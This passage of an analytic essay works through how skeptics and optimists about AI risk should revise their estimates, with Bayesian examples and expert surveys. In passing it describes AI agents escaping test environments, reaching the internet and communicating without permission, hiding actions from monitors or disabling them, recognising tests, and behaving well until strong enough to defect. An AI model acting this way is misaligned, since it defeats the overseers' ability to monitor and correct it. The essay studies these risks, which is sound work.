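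Three weeks later, METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Finding and repairing flaws makes a system safer, but each new batch also suggests that there were more than anyone had thought, and outsiders can't yet tell how many remain.

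### Whether companies will use the safeguards they have

In July, OpenAI's failure to use safeguards mattered as much as any technical limit. The company already ran chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but had not turned them on for the evaluations that led to the attack. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

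An expert on neural networks could have known that the monitors worked and still misjudged the risk by making a wrong assumption about where the company would use them. Someone who studies industrial accidents might have been less surprised, because warnings that reach one team but not another and safety systems that are off during a test are familiar causes of disasters in other industries.

OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever its strongest models use tools in training or evaluation. It has also paused some of its training twice, at what it calls significant cost. This is evidence that a leading company will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But both pauses followed an escape, and one company's response to a public embarrassment is weak evidence of what its competitors would do.

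The AI model Astra uses a looped transformer, a technique that lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competing developers might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead the industry toward a standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. Engineers can explain what such a standard should measure, but they have no special insight into whether a rival in another country would sign it, or keep to it when breaking it was more profitable.

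Governments are no easier to predict. OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Florida's attorney general then asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. A lawyer could judge his chances of success better than a computer scientist could.

People who work at an AI company know things that outsiders don't, such as which monitors are running and how managers treat bad news. Their testimony is valuable, but its authority comes from what they have seen and extends no further. Expertise in designing better training methods doesn't give a professor that authority.

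### Whether optimists need to know the safety literature

In Field's survey, respondents who were less familiar with safety research were more likely to believe that people could switch an AI off if they needed to. Among academics, 63% had at most heard of scalable oversight, and 70% of instrumental convergence. Whether this unfamiliarity weakens an optimist's judgment depends on which claim the optimist is making.

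Unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts hardly matters for claims about present models. A researcher who has spent years training language models can know how they respond to feedback without having read about instrumental convergence. Unfamiliarity matters more for claims about systems that outperform their overseers, which are the subject of scalable oversight research. A practitioner who has never encountered scalable oversight may still be right that control will last, but probably hasn't considered the main reason to doubt it. Reading about either concept doesn't help much in predicting what companies will do.

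The usual reply is that safety researchers are a biased sample. People who already fear AI are more likely to enter the field, so a worried majority in the field doesn't show that knowledge causes worry. Suppose 100 of 1,000 machine-learning students are worried about AI, and half of them go into safety research along with 5% of the other 900. The field then has 50 worried members and 45 who are not. More than half of its members are worried, compared with a tenth of the students, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

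Field's data can't rule this out, especially because most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with conventional machine learning, so each group knew less about the other's subject.

Self-selection affects the optimists too. Someone who thought advanced AI would probably escape human control might be reluctant to spend a career making it more capable, and those who do choose that career often have money and reputation at stake. If self-selection is a reason to discount one group's opinions, it is also a reason to discount the other's.

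Self-selection among safety researchers is no reason to discount their arguments, which don't depend on why someone entered the field. The claim that people can't reliably grade work they don't understand is just as strong or weak when a lifelong pessimist makes it. But self-selection does undermine any attempt to settle the question by asking what most safety researchers think.

We can partly avoid the problem by looking at people who know the safety literature and still disagree. Belrose and Pope answer its main arguments in detail, and Leike is more hopeful than his colleague Hubinger, so people can evidently know the subject well without being pessimists. But these optimists have at least had to explain why methods that work on present models should keep working when nobody can check the results. We have less reason to rely on the confidence of a practitioner who has never faced that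 question.

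## How each view should change when AI advances faster than expected

Surprisingly fast progress in AI should alarm a capability skeptic much more than a controllability optimist. The skeptic and the optimist who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1% reached that figure differently. The skeptic thought dangerous AI had a 2% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. The optimist put those chances at 80% and 1.25%. If fast progress convinced both that dangerous AI was certain to arrive, and their other estimates stayed the same, the skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise to 50% and the optimist's to only 1.25%.

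Suppose an AI system runs a research laboratory for a year without help, decades before either of them expected it. How much this should change their minds depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If there was a 50% chance of seeing this result so early in a world where dangerous AI arrives by 2100, and a 5% chance in a world where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 10. By Bayes' theorem:

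new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds that dangerous AI arrives by 2100 therefore become:

- The skeptic: (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × 10 ≈ 0.204, or a probability of 17%
- The optimist: (0.80 ÷ 0.20) × 10 = 40, or a probability of 97.6%

If neither of them changes the conditional risk, the skeptic's headline risk rises from 1% to 8.5%, and the optimist's from 1% to 1.2%.

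The choice of 10 is arbitrary, but the contrast between them doesn't depend on it:

| Likelihood ratio | Skeptic's arrival probability | Skeptic's headline risk | Optimist's arrival probability | Optimist's headline risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 2.9% | 92.3% | 1.15% |
| 10 | 17% | 8.5% | 97.6% | 1.22% |
| 30 | 38% | 19% | 99.2% | 1.24% |

The optimist was already fairly sure that dangerous AI would arrive, so evidence about whether it will arrive can't raise his risk estimate above 1.25%, while the skeptic's could rise to 50%.

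A second result is seldom independent of the first. One improvement in training might make a model better at mathematics, programming and hacking, and the skeptic shouldn't count that as three surprises. If the second result were independent and had the same likelihood ratio as the first, her arrival probability would rise to 67%. If it is only twice as likely in a world where dangerous AI arrives, given that the first has happened, her arrival probability rises to 29%.

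If the laboratory result doesn't appear by the date in question, her arrival probability should instead fall from 2% to about 1.1%. A skeptic who makes a clear prediction and turns out to be right has reason to be somewhat more confident in her view.

### Skeptics who have no view about control

Many skeptics have probably never estimated a conditional risk, because they had no need to. If a skeptic puts the arrival probability at 2%, the headline risk can't exceed 2%. A conditional risk of 1% gives a headline risk of 0.02%, and a conditional risk of 90% gives 1.8%. Either figure is low enough for most people to ignore.

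After the surprise, the same two conditional risks give headline risks of 0.2% and 15%. The skeptic therefore can't say how worried she should be until she has thought about control, which she could skip while she was skeptical. Her earlier estimate of 50% won't help much if it only meant she had no idea.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to calculating with such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they reposted in 2026, they argue that estimates of existential risk from AI don't come from any validated model, and that a probability has no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without evidence. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

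Their objection is a strong reason not to base a law on the skeptic's 8.5%. The likelihood ratio of 10 is as much a guess as the figures it multiplies. But the calculation can still help check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. If someone says that a result astonished her, that dangerous AI would be very hard to control, and that her estimate of the risk hasn't changed, she has made a mistake somewhere, even if none of her numbers is very reliable.

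### How a surprise can affect control

So far the optimist has kept his conditional risk at 1.25%. He can't assume this is right, because faster progress may also change how well people can control AI.

The most obvious problem is that people have less time to prepare. Suppose the optimist expected dangerous AI in 2060 and thought that safety research would halve the conditional risk every twenty years until then. If the surprise brings his date forward to 2040, he loses one halving, so his conditional risk doubles to 2.5% and his headline risk becomes 2.4%. If he expected the risk to halve every ten years, he loses two halvings and his headline risk becomes 4.9%. The risk estimate should rise much less for an optimist who thinks present methods are already good enough than for one who was counting on future research.

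Faster progress than expected may also mean that AI systems become too capable for the people and tools overseeing them. If the optimist expected oversight to catch 89% of alignment failures and now expects it to catch only 78%, the share it misses rises from 11% to 22%, and his conditional risk doubles. A fairly small loss of confidence in one safeguard therefore has the same effect as losing twenty years of preparation in the slower case.

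AI can make up for some or all of the lost time by helping with safety research. If safety researchers expected twenty years and now have five, they can still do as much work as they planned if AI makes them four times as productive. If AI only triples their productivity, they can do fifteen years' worth. The optimist should also ask whether AI speeds up the right work, since the automated researchers succeeded on problems where people could score the answers. AI also speeds up capability research, which could shorten the five years.

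These effects could roughly cancel out, so faster progress doesn't automatically refute controllability optimism, but the optimist needs a reason to think they do. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). This is one expert's judgment, but he has experience trying to make AI controllable.

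### When control visibly fails

The optimist should change his mind much more if he sees control fail. Imagine a company discovers that one of its AI systems has been disabling its monitors and hiding this for weeks. Suppose the chance of seeing such a failure is 50% if control will fail at the danger threshold, and 10% if it will hold. Because the failure is five times as likely if control will fail, seeing it raises the conditional risk from 1.25% to about 6%. Together with the higher arrival probability, this gives a headline risk of 5.8%.

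We can apply the same two pieces of news to the skeptic:

| | Skeptic's headline risk | Optimist's headline risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 1% | 1% |
| After the capability surprise only | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| After the control failure only | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| After both | 14% | 5.8% |

The control failure alone barely changes the skeptic's estimate, because she still thinks the dangerous system will probably never exist. If the optimist also doubles his conditional risk because people have less time, his estimate after both pieces of news is 11%. But if the control failure convinced him that oversight is weaker, he has already allowed for that evidence and should not count it twice.

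Some low-risk forecasters have said in advance that they would react much like the optimist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight forecasters, nearly all superforecasters, how various events would change their estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Their average estimate was 0.25%. The table shows the average factor by which each event would multiply a forecaster's estimate.

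| Event | Factor |
|---|---|
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | 1.0 |
| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030 | 1.1 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system for seeking power | 2.4 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 2.5 |
| Experts conclude that a leading AI system behaved deceptively in a costly incident | 3.2 |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 13.4 |
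| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response is ineffective | 23.2 |

The average forecaster would be no more worried if AI reached human-level intelligence, but would roughly triple their estimate of the risk if AI systems behaved deceptively. Revenue is an exception to the pattern because it is a sign that AI is useful, not that people have lost control of it.

These averages are fragile because only seven or eight people answered each question, so one extreme answer can dominate. For every question, at least one person learned little or nothing from the event. The forecasters may also not react as they predicted. When seven of them returned several months later to consider combinations of these events, two had raised their estimates about fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues think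 the two may have responded to recent events or to thinking through the scenarios.

### Why good behavior may prove little

Good behavior by many AI systems is strong evidence for optimism only if a system that will later escape control would probably have behaved badly by now. Otherwise, the optimist can't rely on it to offset a control failure.

Early AI systems would often behave well even if control were going to fail later. A system with bad goals that understood its situation would have a reason to cooperate until it was strong enough to succeed. A weak system may also never get an opportunity to do serious harm, or people may be able to correct its work because they still understand it. If the chance of seeing good behavior is 99% when control will hold and 90% when it will fail, then seeing it only lowers the optimist's conditional risk from 1.25% to 1.14%. A thousand more examples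 may add little if they all have the same explanation.

A test that a badly aligned system would probably fail is much more informative. For example, researchers could give a system a tempting chance to break the rules when it seems no one is watching. If systems that will stay under control pass 95% of the time and systems that won't pass 30% of the time, a pass lowers the conditional risk to 0.4%. The 30% figure is hard to verify because a capable system may recognize the test.

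#### Incidents and quiet periods

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and engineers catch it. The optimist says this shows the safeguards work. If no agent had broken out, he would have said this showed the systems were safe. If he would have been reassured whatever happened, he should have been more confident from the start, and he has learned nothing from the events.

Using the figures for the concealed failure, the optimist should expect to see one with a probability of 10.5%:

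(0.9875 × 0.10) + (0.0125 × 0.50) = 0.105

If he sees one, his conditional risk rises to about 6%, and if he doesn't, it falls to 0.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is, has to equal the 1.25% he started with, so a rise in one case requires a fall in the other.

The optimist can reasonably be reassured by both a quiet year and an incident that engineers catch within minutes, as long as some other outcome would worry him, such as an incident that goes unnoticed for a week. He should specify that outcome beforehand, because he may be tempted to decide afterwards that eight days was quick. The same rule applies to the pessimist. She isn't learning from the evidence if she treats every incident as proof of danger and every quiet period as proof that the AI is hiding something.

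An incident's prior probability also limits how much it should raise an estimate of risk. McCaslin and colleagues note that an event can't raise an estimate by more than a factor of one divided by the event's probability. In 2026 the median expert on LEAP gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Such an event could multiply that expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by at most 1.6, but it could multiply the estimate of someone who had given it a 2% chance by as much as 50.

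Small disasters are still worth counting. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford is rather skeptical of what probabilities of AI harms achieve, but he points out that we can observe smaller losses of money or life, and that these may be evidence about larger risks (Harford, 2026). This seems right for accidents caused by ordinary carelessness. It is less clear for a system that behaves well until it can win, because such a system might cause no small disasters at all.

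### What experts expect from rapid progress

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a more direct attempt to measure how faster progress affects the risk. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked the LEAP panel how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panelists answered for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimates, which don't assume either scenario. The medians were:

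| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely by 2100 as slow progress does. But an expert with the median views who learned that progress had been rapid would only go from 5% to 10%, because nobody starts out certain that progress will be slow. This change is much smaller than the skeptic's and larger than the optimist's.

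A higher chance of arrival doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between the scenarios. In the survey before this one, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. If the two scenarios differed only in the chance of AGI, it would have to be five times as likely with rapid progress, and so at most 20% likely with slow progress. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert had given the slow scenario a 28% chance. Even if AGI were certain in every other case, its overall probability would then be only about 78%:

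(0.28 × 0.20) + (0.72 × 1) ≈ 0.78

This argument is rough, because it combines medians and averages from different surveys, and the 28% comes from a question whose wording is disputed. It also treats AGI as the danger threshold. Still, it suggests that many experts think speed itself makes AI more dangerous. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as much as 10% of humanity, and some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules.

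#### A measure of more than loss of control

We can't use the 10% as an estimate of the risk from losing control of AI, because it could also include misuse, such as a terrorist attack with a virus that AI helped design. Some panelists attributed a large share of all catastrophic risk to AI because they thought it was becoming involved in every path to catastrophe. The median expert put that share at about two-thirds if AI progress is rapid and 30% if it is slow.

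The panel expected misuse to grow with capability. The median expert forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $70 billion in 2031 with rapid AI progress and $46 billion with slow progress. The difference has little to do with AI escaping control. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which collected expert judgments on 24 kinds of risk, also treats weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and dangerous capabilities as separate problems. Its experts gave each a greater than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm even after practical countermeasures.

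The LEAP question also leaves out some ways of losing control, such as AI taking permanent command of the world without killing a tenth of its people. The figure might therefore be too high or too low as a measure of what the skeptic and the optimist disagree about. The panel also includes people who aren't practitioners.

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks AI models similar questions, some of which are more relevant here. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook combines forecasts from four leading models and treats human disempowerment separately from mass deaths. In September 2026, the combined forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, more than twice the experts' figure. Each model also predicted the best score any AI would achieve six months later on a general index of capability. When a model assumed a higher score, one it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded, its estimated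 probability of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42.

That increase is small, as we would expect from a small surprise over a short period. But the models learned from human writing about AI risk, so they may be repeating the opinion that faster progress is dangerous rather than providing independent evidence for it.

### Keeping the number and changing the reason

When AI advances faster than expected, a skeptic may stop arguing that powerful AI won't arrive soon and argue instead that it will be controllable. Her estimate of the risk stays at 1%, and only her reason for it changes. This can be legitimate, but it requires her to become much more confident that AI can be controlled.

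Her arrival probability is now 17%, so to keep the headline risk at 1% she has to lower her conditional risk from 50% to 5.9%. To justify that, she needs evidence that is sixteen times more likely if control will hold than if it will fail. After a second, independent surprise of the same size, she would have to lower the conditional risk to 1.5%. If someone's confidence in control keeps rising by just enough to cancel each new result, they are probably choosing reasons to fit their low estimate.

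The switch is easiest to defend if she held both views all along, as about a fifth of the respondents in Field's survey seem to have done. In that case, her conditional risk was already low, and faster progress removes one of her reasons for expecting low risk but leaves the other. Her overall risk estimate should still rise in proportion to the probability that advanced AI arrives.

She might also have learned something about control from the surprise. Perhaps she gave a 50% conditional risk because she imagined dangerous AI as an alien planner with a single fixed goal, and the system that surprised her was a language model that understands ordinary instructions. Learning what kind of system is likely to become dangerous is a good reason to revise her estimate. But she then has to consider all the evidence about that kind of system, including the cases where it understood an instruction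 and disobeyed it.

She can't conclude that AI will be easier to control just because it is more capable than she expected, unless she can explain how one leads to the other. She can test her reason for trusting control by asking whether it would have persuaded her the week before the surprise. If it would have, she can use it now, though she might wonder why she had put the conditional risk at 50%. If not, she should be able to say what she has learned since.

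It helps to write down, before AI advances faster than expected, how much such an advance would change one's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 expert forecasters do this in a study about people using language models to make biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes how they estimated the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put this annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a virology troubleshooting test.

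The experts and forecasters didn't expect these capabilities until at least 2030, but later research suggested that AI already had some of them. An expert who accepted the earlier figures should now think the annual risk is up to five times as high, unless new safeguards have reduced it. She can disagree with her earlier estimate, but she can't claim that she never considered what the result would mean. This case concerns misuse, but the same method would work for loss of control.

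### When the benchmark was wrong

A skeptic can also respond to a surprise by arguing that AI passed the test but the test didn't measure what matters. Skeptics have often been right about this, and critics are too quick to call it moving the goalposts. The answers may have been in the system's training data, the test may contain very few problems, or high scores may not lead to useful work outside the test.

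The fairest way to judge a capability skeptic's dismissal of a high test score is to ask what she would have said if the AI had failed. If she would have treated a low score as evidence that dangerous AI was far away, she has to treat a high score as evidence that it is closer. Her dismissal is more justified if she criticized the test before the result, or if she has since found a specific fault that would also have made her ignore a failure. She should then name a better test and say what result on it would change her mind.

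Finding a fault in a result usually weakens it as evidence but doesn't make it worthless. If the skeptic decides that the likelihood ratio was 3 rather than 10, her headline risk falls from 8.5% to 2.9%, which is still almost three times the original 1%. To return to 1%, she needs to believe that the result was equally likely whether or not dangerous AI was coming.

People who expect AI soon can also change their criteria after seeing a new model. The AI Futures Project reported in 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must be able to complete, with 80% reliability, before it can automate coding. He cut it from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He may well be right, and the group explains the change and admits that METR's measure has flaws. By the same reasoning, a skeptic may raise the requirement after seeing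 the model fail at real work. Both should explain what they saw that the benchmark didn't measure.

LEAP panelists drew different conclusions from the same period. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 15% raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than one point on the institute's scale and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Those who lowered it may have concluded that impressive test results were having little effect on society. That view is coherent, but it needs evidence about society, not just a dislike of benchmarks.

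### What each view recommends doing now

Cappelen and colleagues argue that each of their survival stories requires a different strategy. If science prevents AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, which is the strongest form of capability skepticism, nobody needs to do anything to avert extinction. Safety researchers should instead work on less dramatic problems, such as malfunctioning systems, misinformation, and people losing abilities because they rely on machines.

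This is good advice for someone who is certain of the barrier. It is much worse for the skeptic after her surprise, because she now sees a 17% chance of a system that she has no confidence anyone could control. If a research program could halve the conditional risk for either practitioner's kind of AI, it would lower her headline risk by 4.2 percentage points and the optimist's by only 0.6. She therefore has about seven times as much reason as he does to fund research on control, although he is the one who believes it will succeed. Before the surprise, the benefit would have been about half a percentage point for each of them.

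A skeptic whom AI progress has not yet surprised can prepare by writing down which test results would make her think advanced AI is more likely to arrive. She can also support independent testing of new models. Both steps take little effort, and they would give her more time to respond if her skepticism proved wrong.

Optimists who rely on alignment should invest in technical methods for giving AI acceptable goals. Cappelen and colleagues add that we should treat AI systems well. If AI is not inherently hostile to people, giving it rights and treating it as a partner might lead to peace, while trying to dominate it might provoke a conflict. They also suggest developing the space industry, so that people and AI have less reason to compete for resources. These proposals make sense only if AI systems have goals that our treatment of them can frustrate. An optimist who thinks AI systems will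 always be tools has no reason to adopt these proposals, and could reasonably worry that giving AI more rights would make it harder to switch off.

Optimists who rely on oversight should pay for tools that detect and disable misaligned systems. Cappelen and colleagues expect these tools to be expensive. Faster progress makes funding them more urgent, because the tools have to be ready by the time the systems are.

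#### Preventing accidents or using them

Someone who loses faith in both technical barriers and control may hope instead for a ban on advanced AI research. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the most likely ways to bring about a ban, so this strategy conflicts with ordinary safety work, which aims to prevent accidents. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, no one restricts further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

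They therefore recommend "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or near miss to win support for a ban. An accident is more likely to win that support if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers can't plausibly promise to fix the problem with a small change. They suggest blaming the whole industry, not just a few careless companies. They also see some reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for damage after an accident over licensing rules meant to prevent one.

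The story is a useful warning against treating a successful rescue as proof of lasting safety, but it is a weak argument for letting accidents happen. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that preventing a particular accident may be right, and that a near miss might be enough to produce a ban. If so, developers could prevent the disaster in 2030 and publish how close it came. Optimists can support that because they want to repair the safeguards, and advocates of a ban can support it because they want the public to know the safeguards nearly failed.

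Governments may also act without a disaster. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows that a government can move quickly. Restricting a release is still a much smaller step than banning the research that produces the next model.

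Slowing development is a less drastic option, and it makes sense if more time makes AI safer. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The optimist who loses twenty years of preparation has good reason to agree with them. An optimist who thinks safety improves only by studying more capable systems has less reason to agree, because a delay might postpone that research as well as the danger.

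Cappelen and colleagues point out that the relevant figure for decisions like these may be the risk given a particular strategy, because the estimate people usually quote already includes a guess about what people will do. The optimist's 1.2% after the capability surprise assumes that someone will build and use the oversight that catches 89% of misaligned systems. Without that oversight, his headline risk would be about 11%. If he cites the 1.2% as a reason not to pay for oversight, his argument depends on the same oversight he advises against funding.
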